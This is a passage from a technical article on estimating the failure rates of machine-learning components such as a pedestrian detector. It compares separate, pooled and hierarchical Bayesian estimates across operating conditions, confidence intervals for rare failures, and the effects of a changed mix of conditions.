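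In the worked example, the model classifies points in a square. The minimum distance was about 0.004 of the square's side, so Zhao and colleagues used a grid of 62,500 cells. They estimated each cell's share of use from the density of observed points nearby, and weighted the cells' error rates by these shares.

Because they estimated the minimum distance from limited data, a cell could still contain points from two classes. They assigned such a cell a failure probability of 1. This conservative choice can raise the estimated overall error rate by no more than the cell's share of use. The increase is small as long as few demands fall near a class boundary.

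Cells without labelled points are harder to handle. For these, Zhao and colleagues ran the model on random inputs from the cell and took its most common answer as the correct label. If the model is wrong about most of such a cell, this method counts its errors as successes. The researchers acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the model performs very badly in some regions.

The results give some reason for concern that small-cell estimates may be too low. On a dataset with sparse points, the ordinary test error was 8.0%, but the small-cell estimate was only 0.83%. On a denser dataset, the two were much closer, at 0.79% and 0.52%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low estimates to the models' stability under small changes to the input. The treatment of empty cells may also have contributed, since the model's own output is, in effect, used to judge it where data are missing.

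The method also becomes impractical as the number of input dimensions grows. Dividing each of eight dimensions into 250 parts would produce about 1.5 × 10^19 cells. For images of handwritten digits, Zhao and colleagues compressed each image to eight numbers and evaluated only the 170,000 most-used cells. They suggest that an assessor could stop once the evaluated cells cover 99% of use and conservatively set the failure probability of the rest to 1. That would add one percentage point to the estimated error rate, which is more than the pedestrian detector's miss rate of 0.84%.

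In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, much the same team replaced the full partition with a random sample of small regions around the collected images, weighting each region by its estimated share of use. They applied this method to a simulated underwater vehicle and to a ground robot that reads traffic signs. The method produces an overall error rate, so it doesn't help an operator decide about fog. Zhao (2025) reviews this and later estimators in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* and concludes that researchers still lack a rigorous way to turn such results into claims about the safety of a whole system.

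### The growth in the number of cells

Named conditions lead to the same problem more slowly. The number of cells is found by multiplying together the number of values each feature can take. Five kinds of weather and three times of day give 15 cells. Adding four types of road, three levels of traffic and five ranges of distance gives 15 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 900 cells. The 24,650 people in the driving images would then average about 27 per cell. Two more features with three values each would give 8,100 cells and an average of three people per cell. The assessor can limit this growth by merging cells or using an algorithm to choose them.

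Herd and colleagues concede that a realistic ODD may have dozens of features, which would leave many cells with so little data that the prior dominates their estimates. They suggest hierarchical models as one remedy.

When failures are rare, the prior can dominate even in cells that seem to have enough data. With a base rate of 0.5, CUBICS adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every cell. If the true miss rate is 0.5%, the tester can expect only one real miss in 200 demands. The stated uncertainty is only 0.01 at that point, but half the misses behind the estimate are imaginary, so the estimated rate is about twice the true one.

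These imaginary misses add up across cells. Suppose the running example's 10,000 demands and 84 misses were spread over 1,024 cells, each with the same number of demands and the same share of use. The estimated overall miss rate would be (84 + 1,024)/(10,000 + 2,048), or 9.2%, eleven times the observed rate.

An assessor could correct the total by giving every cell a prior miss rate of 0.84%, but the individual estimates would still be mostly noise. With about ten demands per cell, a cell without a miss would get an estimate of 0.1%, and a cell with one miss would get 8.6%. A heavier prior would bring these estimates closer together, but choosing its weight would require knowing how much the cells' true miss rates differ.

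## The case for partial pooling with hierarchical Bayesian models

A hierarchical model uses the test results to estimate how much the cells' true error rates differ, and this determines how strongly each cell's estimate depends on the others. A cell with few demands gets an estimate close to the common value if the rates are similar, and close to its own observed error rate if they vary widely.

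Suppose again that a tester runs 100 demands in each of 100 cells, and that the true error rate is 1% everywhere. Chance alone gives the observed rates a standard deviation of about one percentage point. If their standard deviation is no larger than that, the hierarchical model treats the variation as chance and moves every estimate close to 1%, including those for the 37 or so cells without a failure. If the standard deviation were three points instead, chance would explain only about a ninth of the variance, and the estimates would stay near the observed rates.

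### A common distribution for the error rates

Let cell k have n_k demands, x_k failures and an unknown error rate θ_k. The *beta-binomial* model, the simplest hierarchical model for failure counts, has three levels:

1. Demands within a cell fail independently at the cell's error rate, so x_k ~ Binomial(n_k, θ_k).
2. The error rates of all the cells come from one common distribution, θ_k ~ Beta(a, b).
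3. The assessor either estimates a and b from the counts in all the cells (*empirical Bayes*) or gives them a prior of their own, called a *hyperprior* (*full Bayes*).

CUBICS also starts each cell from a Beta prior, but its assessor fixes that prior in advance. In a hierarchical model, the other cells' results determine the prior. Using their results this way makes sense only if the assessor accepts *exchangeability*, the judgement that nothing known before seeing the data distinguishes one cell's rate from another's.

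For given a and b, the update rule for a Beta prior follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probability of a cell's results by the prior. Leaving out the subscripts and the constants, this gives

θ^x (1 − θ)^(n − x) × θ^(a − 1) (1 − θ)^(b − 1) = θ^(a + x − 1) (1 − θ)^(b + n − x − 1).

The right-hand side is the formula for another Beta distribution, Beta(a + x, b + n − x). Statisticians call a prior *conjugate* if, as here, the posterior belongs to the same family, a property that Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, recommend for its simple formulas. The cell's estimated error rate is the mean of this distribution:

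(a + x)/(a + b + n) = w × x/n + (1 − w) × a/(a + b), where w = n/(n + a + b).

The estimate is therefore a weighted average of the cell's observed rate, x/n, and the mean of the common distribution, a/(a + b). The sum a + b is the *strength* of the prior, measured in demands. When a cell has a + b demands, its observed rate and the common mean get equal weight. The pull toward the common mean is called *shrinkage*, and it is strongest in cells with few demands.

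Separate and pooled estimates are the two extremes of this formula. As a + b approaches zero, w approaches 1 and each cell's estimate approaches its observed rate, so the estimate for fog returns to 0%. As a + b grows without limit, w approaches 0 and the common distribution narrows to a single rate, whose best-fitting value is the pooled estimate.

### The pedestrian detector with a Beta(2, 198) prior

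Suppose the common distribution for the pedestrian detector is Beta(2, 198), with a strength of 200 demands. Its mean is 1.0%, the unweighted average of the four observed miss rates. This is higher than the pooled rate of 0.84% because the clear-day cell gets only a quarter of the weight, though it supplies 70% of the demands.

| Cell | Misses / demands | Observed rate | Weight on own data | Partially pooled rate |
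|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 35 / 7,000 | 0.50% | 97% | 0.51% |
| Clear night | 30 / 2,000 | 1.50% | 91% | 1.45% |
| Rain | 19 / 950 | 2.00% | 83% | 1.83% |
| Fog | 0 / 50 | 0% | 20% | 0.80% |

The estimated miss rates for the three cells with plenty of data barely change, while the estimate for fog rises from 0% to 0.8%. Weighting the new rates by the operational profile gives an overall miss rate of 0.83%, almost the same as before.

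The upper 95% bound for fog falls from 5.8% to about 1.9%. Without borrowing from the other cells, the tester would need 157 fog demands without a miss to reach that bound, so the assumption about how fog relates to those cells takes the place of 107 more demands. The Beta(2, 198) prior sets the upper 95% bound at 2.4% before any fog test, and the 50 fog demands lower it only to about 1.9%.

The assumption also makes a high miss rate in fog look almost impossible. If the true rate were 5%, the detector would have an 8% chance of handling all 50 demands without a miss. But under a Beta(2, 198) prior, the probability of a rate above 5% is about 1 in 2,400 before the fog test and 1 in 25,000 after it. An assessor who suspects that fog could blind the camera in a way that rain and darkness don't has no reason to accept those probabilities.

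### What four cells reveal about the spread

Beta(2, 198) was a round-number choice. Under empirical Bayes, the assessor looks for the a and b that make the observed counts most probable. Averaging the binomial probability over all the error rates in the common distribution gives the probability of x failures in n demands:

P(x) = C(n, x) × B(a + x, b + n − x)/B(a, b),

where B is the beta function, the constant that scales a Beta distribution so that its total probability is 1. The assessor multiplies these probabilities across the cells and maximises the product. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, use this method to fit results from language models, with the option of mixing up to four Beta distributions when one fits poorly.

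For the pedestrian detector, the best fit is about Beta(3.5, 286), which has a mean of 1.2% and a strength of about 290 demands. With this prior, the estimate for fog is 1.0%, with an upper bound of 2.1%. But the product of probabilities under Beta(2, 198) is about three-quarters of its maximum, so the counts give almost no reason to prefer one prior to the other.

A standard likelihood-ratio test at the 5% level would not reject any pooling strength from roughly 40 to 1,500 demands. At the low end, fog's own data would get a weight of 55%, and its estimated miss rate would be 0.5%. At the high end, the weight would be 3% and the estimate 1.1%. The data from the four cells are enough to show that the miss rates differ, but not to determine how much fog's estimate should draw on the other cells.

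More driving in the same four conditions would not solve this, because even an assessor who knew all four true rates exactly would have only four draws from which to estimate the spread of the common distribution. With four draws from a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 0.57 to 3.7 times the observed value, compared with 0.88 to 1.16 times for 100 draws. Learning the spread takes many cells. Providing them is one advantage of a finer partition, but it is lost when each cell's rate is estimated separately.

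### Empirical Bayes and full Bayes

Empirical Bayes treats the best-fitting a and b as known, so its intervals are too narrow, especially with few cells. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* that their posterior does not fully include the uncertainty in the prior they estimated.

A rough calculation for fog shows the size of the problem. Under the best-fitting prior, the posterior standard deviation of the miss rate is about 0.55 percentage points. The mean of the common distribution is also uncertain by about 0.4 points, and that mean has 85% of the weight in fog's estimate, so it contributes another 0.34 points. The combined standard deviation is √(0.55² + 0.34²) = 0.65 points, before allowing for any uncertainty about the prior's strength.

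A fully Bayesian analysis includes both kinds of uncertainty by averaging the results over all plausible values of a and b, weighting each pair by how well it fits the counts and by the hyperprior. With hundreds of cells the choice of hyperprior hardly matters, but with four it can largely determine how strongly the cells' estimates are pooled.

Hyperpriors that look vague can encode strong assumptions. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) gives a and b independent exponential distributions, each with a mean of 10,000, to allow a wide range of values. The prior mean of the strength is then 20,000 demands, and the prior probability of a strength below 290, the best fit for the pedestrian detector, is less than 1 in 2,000. This prior does little harm on the paper's image benchmark, where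 every task has at least 711 test images. For the pedestrian detector, it would favor much heavier pooling than the counts support.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute's framework, makes a similar assumption, but in log-odds, the logarithm of successes divided by failures. Success rates vary around a common mean on this scale. The hyperprior favors standard deviations of about 0.1 or less, so a typical cell's odds lie within about 10% of the common value. But the pedestrian detector's miss rate is four times as high in rain as on a clear day.

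In their first example, a language model got 47% of coding questions and 84% of reasoning questions right, a difference of almost 1.8 in log-odds. With 1,257 and 6,768 questions, the data outweighed the hyperprior. With 30 questions of each kind, the same hyperprior would have pulled the two estimates much closer together. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating results from the prior before analyzing the data, which would reveal that the hyperprior favors similar accuracies. An assessor with only a few cells should also report how the bound for fog changes under other reasonable hyperpriors.

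### Origins in statistics and nuclear risk assessment

The idea of improving separate averages by combining them goes back to the statistician Charles Stein, who showed in 1956 that, for three or more normally distributed quantities, some other estimator has a lower expected total squared error than the separate averages, whatever the true values are. Shrinking the averages toward a common value is one way to do this. Herbert Robbins introduced empirical Bayes in the same year. In 1979, Robert Fay and Roger Herriot applied Stein's approach to census data to estimate incomes in small places, and their model is still standard in survey statistics.

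Stein's guarantee applies to the total error over all the cells, so the estimate for an individual cell can get worse. Suppose fog had five misses in 50 demands, an observed rate of 10%. With a Beta(2, 198) prior, its estimate would be (2 + 5)/250 = 2.8%. If fog were that much harder than the other conditions, shrinkage would hide most of the difference while improving the estimates for ordinary cells.

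Nuclear risk analysts have long had the same difficulty with equipment such as pumps and valves. A plant may have no record of a certain type of pump failing to start, although other plants with similar pumps do. In 1983, Stan Kaplan described a "two-stage" Bayesian procedure for this situation. The analyst uses the records of all the plants to estimate how the failure rate varies between plants, then updates that distribution with the record of the plant in question. Plants correspond to operating conditions, but an analyst can often draw on dozens of plants, while the pedestrian detector has four conditions.

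In *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016), Corani, Benavoli and colleagues applied a hierarchical model to the results of two classifiers on many data sets. They found that analysing the data sets jointly gave a lower estimation error than averaging the results on each one separately.

### How much error partial pooling removes

Researchers can measure the benefit of partial pooling by taking a full set of results and giving the estimator only a small sample. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) did this for four language models on a range of question sets, most of them divided by topic or task into 40 to more than 200 subgroups. It drew 1,000 samples from each set and compared the estimated accuracy in each subgroup with the accuracy on the full set.

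On multiple-choice questions, empirical Bayes had a mean squared error about 30% lower on average than separate estimates. Most of the improvement came in subgroups with at most 15 sampled questions. Its 95% intervals were about 20% narrower, though in some cases they contained the true value less than 95% of the time. On one set of text-generation tasks with mostly large subgroups, empirical Bayes had a higher mean squared error than separate estimates (0.0016 against 0.0010).

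Fogliato and colleagues shrank the estimates toward the predictions of a regression, rather than toward a plain average. The regression predicted each subgroup's accuracy from features such as the language model's confidence in its answers. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, tested the shrinkage and the regression separately. They estimated the accuracy of the language model phi-4 on 34 types of task from 932 graded answers, about 27 per type, and repeated the sampling 100 times.

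Shrinking toward a common mean reduced the typical error only from 8.19 to 8.04 percentage points. Shrinking toward a value based on how difficult each task type had been for earlier models reduced it to 6.75 points. The common mean probably helped little because phi-4's accuracy varied much more between task types than chance could explain, so the hierarchical model left most estimates nearly unchanged.

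Ergun and colleagues found even less reason to borrow across conditions that differ widely. They predicted how AI systems would do on a benchmark after seeing 0 to 31 of the systems' results, for 79 system-benchmark pairs. They scored the predictions by the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25.

A prior with a strength of 2 scored 0.200, compared with 0.209 for a strength of 8 and 0.229 for a strength of 32. The prior's mean came from public results on other benchmarks, but a mean of 50% for every pair did just as well. The strength was chosen using these same 79 pairs, so the exact value may not carry over to other data. The formula for w also implies that a weak prior works best when success rates span most of the range from 0 to 100%. A good detector whose error rates all lie within a few percentage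 points of each other would justify a much stronger prior.

### Repeated attempts and the number of tasks

Partial pooling has a clearer advantage when the assessor wants to know how long a run of successes will last. Tironi and colleagues used 104 model-benchmark pairs, with 80 recorded attempts at each task. They used only five attempts per task to predict the chance that all of 60 attempts succeed, and the chance of at least one success, averaged over all horizons up to 60 attempts.

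Estimating each task separately does badly here for much the same reason as it does for fog. A model that succeeds at a task 90% of the time has a 59% chance of getting the first five attempts right. If it does, the separate estimate will be 100%, which implies that the model would succeed in 60 out of 60 attempts, although the true chance of that is about 0.2%. Fitting a common distribution to all the tasks corrects for this.

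| Benchmarks | Tasks in each | Error with separate rates | Error with a common distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, first collection | 30 | 12.9 points | 4.8 points |
| Competition mathematics, second collection | 30–53 | 14.8 points | 6.6 points |
| Graduate-level questions | 3,600 | 13.7 points | 1.4 points |

The standard direct estimator, which makes separate estimates, was more accurate than the fitted distribution on every collection when there were at least as many observed attempts as attempts in the prediction.

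The results also confirm that precision depends heavily on the number of cells, which are tasks in this case. With five attempts at each of 30 tasks, the 95% intervals for the benchmark as a whole were 25 to 30 percentage points wide. In one example with five attempts at each of 3,600 tasks, they were about 2.7 points wide. The 30-task intervals contained the reference value for all 20 models tested, so their width seems to accurately reflect how little information 30 tasks provide about the common distribution.

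Demands within a cell may not share one error rate. Luettgau and colleagues analysed 11,650 attempts by four language models at 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. On most tasks, the models either nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. A beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary within each group of attempts, fitted these results better than an otherwise identical binomial model. When failures cluster like this, n overstates the information in a cell, and the formula for w puts too much weight on the cell's own record.

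### Gains that come from the prior

Some reported advantages of hierarchical models come from how researchers set up the comparison. Longjohn and colleagues simulated two models on three tasks with 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. Both models got exactly half the questions right on the two large tasks. On the 200-question task, model A got 100 right and model B got 115. Model B's true accuracy on that task was 2.5 percentage points higher than model A's.

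A conventional interval for the difference in average accuracy included zero, while the hierarchical model's interval excluded zero in B's favor. But that model's prior carried as much weight as about 4,000 questions per task, and its mean was 50% for A and 52.5% for B. The model would have put B ahead without any test results. The example shows how accurate prior knowledge can help an assessor, but none of the gain came from sharing data between tasks.

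The hierarchical model made almost no difference on the image benchmark. Its interval for the best model's average accuracy was 67.7% to 68.2%, compared with 67.8% to 68.1% by the conventional method. Longjohn and colleagues had to simulate the individual answers from published accuracies, but each task's test set is so large that any method would give similar results.

*HiBayES* is also weaker evidence for partial pooling than it first appears. Luettgau and colleagues concluded that conventional methods are overconfident because conventional error bars were much narrower than their own intervals, but they compared 95% intervals with single standard errors, which correspond to about 68% intervals. For the coding questions, an ordinary 95% interval would be 44% to 50%, close to their 44% to 49%. Their examples also use real benchmark results whose true rates are unknown, so the examples can't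 show whether hierarchical estimates are more accurate in small samples.

A simulation can supply the true rates, but the researcher has to choose them, including those for the nearly empty cells. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) estimates test scores for small groups of students, some with three or fewer students in the sample. Shrinking the estimates for these smallest groups toward the overall mean worked well because their true means in the simulation were close to it. A simulation of the pedestrian detector would favor partial pooling for the same reason if it drew fog's miss rate from the same distribution as the other three.

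Assessors most need help with cells that have no failures, but real data provide little evidence of how well the method works there. Kawano and colleagues' model requires an estimate of the sampling variance in each cell, which is zero when all the sampled answers are right or all are wrong. They left such cells out of the comparison, and from the start they excluded a task type that phi-4 always answered correctly. The beta-binomial model doesn't have this problem with a cell like fog. But the AI systems in these studies mostly failed far more than 1% of the time, so the measured gains may not carry over to a detector that misses one pedestrian in a hundred.

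## How many failures a condition needs before its own rate is useful

Once a condition has enough failures, the assessor can estimate its error rate without data from other conditions. The number needed depends on the purpose of the estimate. With a few failures, the condition's observed rate is often a better estimate than the pooled rate, but comparing the condition with a safety requirement usually takes 15 or more failures.

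### When a cell's own rate beats the pooled rate

Suppose an assessor must estimate a cell's true error rate θ_k with either the rate observed in its n_k demands or the pooled rate. The observed rate is right on average but varies from test to test. Its expected squared error is therefore its variance, which is about θ_k/n_k when failures are rare. The pooled rate varies much less, but it estimates the overall rate θ, so its squared error is about (θ_k − θ)². The cell's own rate is the better estimate if

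θ_k/n_k < (θ_k − θ)².

Let r = θ_k/θ, the ratio of the cell's rate to the average. Rearranging gives

n_k θ_k > (r/(r − 1))².

The left-hand side is the expected number of failures in the cell. For several ratios, the table gives the break-even point and the expected number of failures at which the tester has a roughly even chance of finding a difference from the average that is significant at the 5% level.

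| Cell's rate relative to the average | Expected failures at break-even | Expected failures for an even chance of significance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.25 | 9 |
| 2 times | 4 | 15 |
| 1.5 times | 9 | 35 |
| 1.1 times | 121 | 465 |

In the running example, the observed miss rate in rain is 2.0%, or 2.4 times the pooled rate of 0.84%. If that is the true ratio, the break-even point is about three expected misses, which takes about 150 rain demands. The test had 950 rain demands and 19 misses. The standard error of the rain estimate is about 0.5 percentage points, while the pooled rate would be wrong for rain by almost 1.2 points.

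The break-even point in the last row of the table is too high for a test of this size because the formula ignores the sampling error of the pooled rate. With only 84 misses in total, that error is about 0.09 points, slightly more than the 0.08-point gap between the average rate and a cell at 1.1 times the average. Including the sampling error lowers the break-even point from 121 expected misses to about 55.

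The assessor doesn't know r. At the break-even point, the cell's true rate is exactly one standard error from the average, so the data can seldom show that the cell has reached that point. Suppose a cell has four failures where the average rate would predict two. The 95% interval for the expected number of failures runs from 1.1 to 10.2, so the cell's rate could be from about half the average to about five times the average.

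With 50 demands in fog, fog's own miss rate is the better estimate if the true rate is above about 3.5% or below about 0.2%. Between those values, the pooled rate is better. A detector that misses 3.5% of pedestrians in fog would still have a 17% chance of detecting all 50, so a test with no misses can't show which estimate is better. Partial pooling combines the two rates instead of choosing one, but the assessor then has to decide how much weight to give each.

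### Failures needed for a precise estimate

Being more accurate than the pooled rate is a low standard when the pooled rate is badly wrong. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, instead judge an estimate by its margin of error as a percentage of the rate, and recommend a margin between 10% and 50%. By the usual normal approximation, a margin of 50% requires about 15 expected failures, 40% requires 24, and 10% requires 384. With 19 misses, the estimate for rain has a margin of about 45%.

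A fixed margin of error can lead to a useless test. If the true rate is 1% and the tester wants a margin of 4 percentage points, the normal formula gives a sample size of only 24 demands. Most tests of that size have no failures, and the formula then gives an interval of 0 ± 0. McGrath and Burke calculate that the nominal 95% interval would contain the true rate only 21% of the time, which is the chance of seeing at least one failure.

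A pass/fail test also needs more expected failures than the normal formula suggests. Under Wiesbrock's rule, a model with a permitted failure rate p₀ passes if its observed rate is below p₀ − d, where d is the margin of error. He considers a model expected to fail at half the permitted rate. If the tester sets d to p₀/2, the formula gives a test with 3.84 expected failures, and the model passes with three or fewer. But a model that does fail at half the permitted rate would pass only 47% of the time, and one exactly at the limit would pass about 5% of the time, twice the intended 2.5%.

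### Choosing an interval for small counts

The normal formula is also unreliable when a cell has a few failures. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (2023) simulated tests with five expected failures and a true rate of one in a million. The formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 87% of the time. Nearly all the intervals that missed were too low, which is dangerous because they understate the risk. This happens when a test has two or fewer failures. The *Wilson interval*, which calculates the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed rate, contained the true rate 96% of the time. The exact binomial method (*Clopper–Pearson*) did so 98% of the time.

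*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compared methods on test sets of 15 to 100 items, with true rates from 2% to 98%. The table gives the results and each method's upper limit for fog. The fog limits come from two-sided intervals, which allow a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end, so the exact limit is 7.1% rather than the one-sided bound of 5.8%.

| Method | Average coverage | Worst coverage | Average width | Upper limit for fog |
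|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal formula | 82.6% | 16.6% | 18 points | 0% |
| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 18 points | 0% |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 89.0% | 20 points | 4.9% |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 21 points | 7.1% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23 points | 7.1% |

The *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed results. If those results contain no failures, neither do the new samples, so the bootstrap interval has zero width too. The *Jeffreys interval* comes from the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which explains its lower limit for fog.

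Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for ordinary evaluations. For a safety claim about a single cell, Clopper–Pearson is the better choice because its coverage never fell below 95%, and its intervals were only about 10% wider on average. However, McGrath and Burke find that it needs a larger test, with about 40% more demands than the other methods to reach a relative margin of 40%.

*Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) shortens the Clopper–Pearson interval so that its coverage averages 95% over the rates the assessor considers likely. For rates near zero, the adjusted interval is shorter and more accurate than the Wilson or Jeffreys interval. But coverage can be poor if the true rate is far from what the assessor expected, which is the main worry when estimating the error rate in fog.

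### Bounds for cells without failures

Suppose a model completes 10,000 demands without a failure. By the rule of three, the upper 95% bound on its error rate is 0.03%. If the tester divides the demands equally among K conditions, each has 10,000/K demands and a bound of about 3K/10,000. With 100 conditions, each bound is 3%, a hundred times the overall bound.

With 100 equally common cells, weighting the cell bounds by the operational profile and adding them up gives an overall bound of 3%, which is far too high. A cell with a true rate of 3% has about a 5% chance of showing no failures, so the chance that 100 such cells would all show none is about 1 in 10^130.

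Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, solve this by considering all the cells together. If cell k has n_k test demands and a failure rate of θ_k, the chance of seeing no failures in the whole test is approximately e^(−Σ n_k θ_k), where the sum is the expected number of failures. The assessor can rule out any set of rates that makes this chance less than 5%, so the sum can be at most about 3. If the test mix matches the operational profile, dividing by the 10,000 demands gives an overall bound of about 3/10,000, however many cells there are.

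In one example, a tester runs 3,000 demands split across five classes, with between 6 and 1,500 demands in each, and none fails. The upper bound on the overall failure rate is 0.10%, while adding the weighted class bounds would give about 0.48%. The class with six demands has an upper bound of 39% on its own.

Their work comes from nuclear safety, where the classes are kinds of plant incident. Engineers tested the computer-based protection system at the British power station Sizewell B on 5,000 simulated demands to support a claimed failure probability of 1 in 1,000. If ten kinds of incident had each supplied 500 of those demands, a test with no failures would show with 99% confidence that the overall failure rate was below about 0.09%, but only that the rate for each kind was below about 0.9%.

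The cell bounds are still needed despite the low overall bound, because all three expected failures could be in one cell, which would then have a rate of 3% while the others had a rate of zero. The 100 cell bounds also hold simultaneously, with no correction for multiple comparisons, because if any one cell had a rate above 3%, the chance of seeing no failures in the whole test would be less than 5%.

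### How separate priors accumulate

*Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) introduced formulas for software that has passed every test. They combine the test results with a prior and information about the input distribution. However, an assessor who uses a separate prior for each cell can unintentionally make a strong claim about the overall failure probability.

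The imaginary failures in CUBICS add up in this way, and separate uniform priors have the same effect. With N failure-free demands divided equally among K equally common cells, the overall posterior mean is

K/(N + 2K).

| Cells | Demands in each | Bound for each cell | Overall bound | Overall mean with separate uniform priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.10% |
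| 100 | 100 | 3% | 0.03% | 0.98% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 26% | 0.03% | 8.3% |

Going from one cell to 100 raises the estimated overall rate 98-fold, even with no failures, because of the combined effect of the separate priors. A uniform prior on one cell represents ignorance about that cell, but the average of 100 independent uniform rates is almost certain to be close to 50%. Before the test, the assessor has in effect claimed with 95% confidence that the model fails on 44% to 56% of demands.

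Guarro's *Open Conceptual Questions in the Application of Uncertainty Analysis* (2014) discusses the same problem for a system that fails if either of its two parts fails. In ten tests, one part fails once and the other never does. Uniform priors on the parts give a mean failure probability of 24% for the system, while a uniform prior on the whole system gives 17%. Guarro concludes that an assessor can't claim complete ignorance about the parts and the whole at the same time. If the assessor starts with a prior for the whole, the priors for the parts must combine to reproduce it.

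It often makes sense to start with the overall failure rate. Guarro notes that engineers can defend a 1% to 10% range for the failure probability of a typical large American launch vehicle much more easily than they can defend a range for one of its valves. Similarly, an assessor may know roughly how often pedestrian detectors fail overall but have little idea how often they fail in fog.

Researchers disagree on whether such discrepancies reveal a flaw in Bayesian methods. According to *Copula-Based Bayesian Reliability Analysis* (2021), Philipson called them an anomaly and proposed a basic restructuring of the Bayes procedure. *Aggregation Error in Bayesian Analysis of Reliability Systems* (1996) found them almost inevitable. In *Bayesian aggregation error?* (2010), Johnson argued that Bayesian models would be aberrant only if they did not produce them.

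Johnson's view fits Guarro's example. When Guarro derived the system's prior from the parts' priors, the estimate based on each part's data almost matched the one based only on the system's record. He attributed the remaining gap to an approximation, but an exact calculation still gives 23.6% for the first and 23.9% for the second. The estimates can reasonably differ because only the first uses the information about which part failed.

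### Cell priors that fit the overall prior

The simplest fix is to divide the prior's weight among the cells. With K equally common cells, a Beta(1/K, 1/K) prior in each gives an overall mean of 1/(N + 2) after N demands without a failure, the same as one uniform prior on the overall rate. But it makes the individual cells look far too safe. With 100 cells, 100 demands without a failure in one cell would put that cell's upper 95% bound at about 0.003%, a thousandth of the bound from the rule of three. Under this prior, each cell is probably either almost perfect or almost always wrong, so a short run without failures is enough to rule out the second possibility.

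No set of 100 independent priors can reproduce a uniform prior on the overall rate. The average of 100 independent rates has a standard deviation of at most 5 percentage points, compared with 29 points for a uniform distribution. A joint prior has to link the rates, so that a high rate in one cell makes high rates in the others more likely. A hierarchical model does this by drawing all the rates from a common distribution whose mean is uncertain.

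A hierarchical model links conditions, so results in one condition also affect the estimate for another that has no failures. Tunctürk and colleagues used a hierarchical model for chemicals with only one hazard statement, where two of their language models each had no failures in 20 answers. Across a set of reasonable priors, the estimated failure rate ranged from 0.1% to 7.6% for the first model and from 0.2% to 13.7% for the second. The second model's upper end was higher because it had failed on 30 of 70 answers about chemicals with several hazard statements, while the first had not failed on any.

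Even those ranges are probably too narrow, since the 20 answers were about only two chemicals. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted each chemical once instead of counting every answer, the upper end of the first model's overall range rose from 3.6% to 33.5%. An assessor should therefore check how many independent demands produced a cell's failures before comparing those failures with any of these thresholds.

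### The extra uncertainty in CUBICS

Separate priors can also make an overall estimate look much less certain than it is. When Herd and colleagues combined the cells for people, uncertainty increased 21-fold, and across four types of object the increase was 15- to 25-fold. They attribute the difference to cells with little data and to uncertainty about how often each condition occurs, and conclude that the pooled estimate can be overconfident.

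They don't separate the two causes, but their formula allows a rough calculation. For N objects in total, the pooled uncertainty is about 2/N. A single cell's uncertainty is 2/(n_k + 2), and weighting it by the cell's share, n_k/N, also gives about 2/N if the cell has more than a few objects. The total for K such cells is then about 2K/N, or K times the pooled uncertainty.

The paper names five kinds of weather and three times of day, which make 15 cells, so the fixed prior weight in each cell could account for a ratio of up to about 15. The reported ratios were 15.2 for bicycles, 21.0 for trucks, 21.4 for people and 24.6 for cars. On this calculation, the priors account for nearly all of the ratio for bicycles and 60% to 70% of it for the other types. Uncertainty about the mix of conditions could account for the rest, as could cells that the paper doesn't name.

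The ratio would be about as large if the detector had the same recall in every condition, because the calculation doesn't depend on each cell's recall. The extra uncertainty is therefore not evidence that pooling hides differences between conditions. The 17 misses among 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk are much better evidence of that.

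## Whether the mix of conditions in testing matches the mix in use

Suppose an operator takes the pedestrian detector from the running example to a coastal town where fog accounts for 20% of demands instead of 0.5%. The detector, its test record and the pooled miss rate of 0.84% stay the same. The table shows the calculation of the overall miss rate for the new town.

| Cell | Miss rate | Share in the test | Share in the town | Contribution in the town |
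|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.5% | 70% | 50% | 0.25 points |
| Clear night | 1.5% | 20% | 20% | 0.30 points |
| Rain | 2.0% | 9.5% | 10% | 0.20 points |
| Fog | 0% to 5.8% | 0.5% | 20% | 0 to 1.2 points |

The observed rates in the three conditions other than fog contribute 0.75 percentage points to the overall rate. Fog could add between zero and about 1.2 points, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.75% to 1.9%, even if the other three rates are exactly right. The pooled interval of 0.67% to 1.04% covers only the lower part of this range. The true rate will be above that interval if the detector misses more than about 1.5% of pedestrians in fog, which is lower than its miss rate in rain.

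A larger test with the old mix would fix this slowly, because only one demand in 200 would be foggy. Meanwhile, the pooled interval would narrow around the miss rate for the wrong mix. Partial pooling put fog's miss rate at 0.8%, which gives a total of 0.91% for the town, but the 0.8% rests mostly on the assumption that fog resembles the other conditions. That assumption hardly affected the total when fog had a weight of 0.5%, and it matters 40 times as much at 20%.

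### A distribution for an uncertain mix

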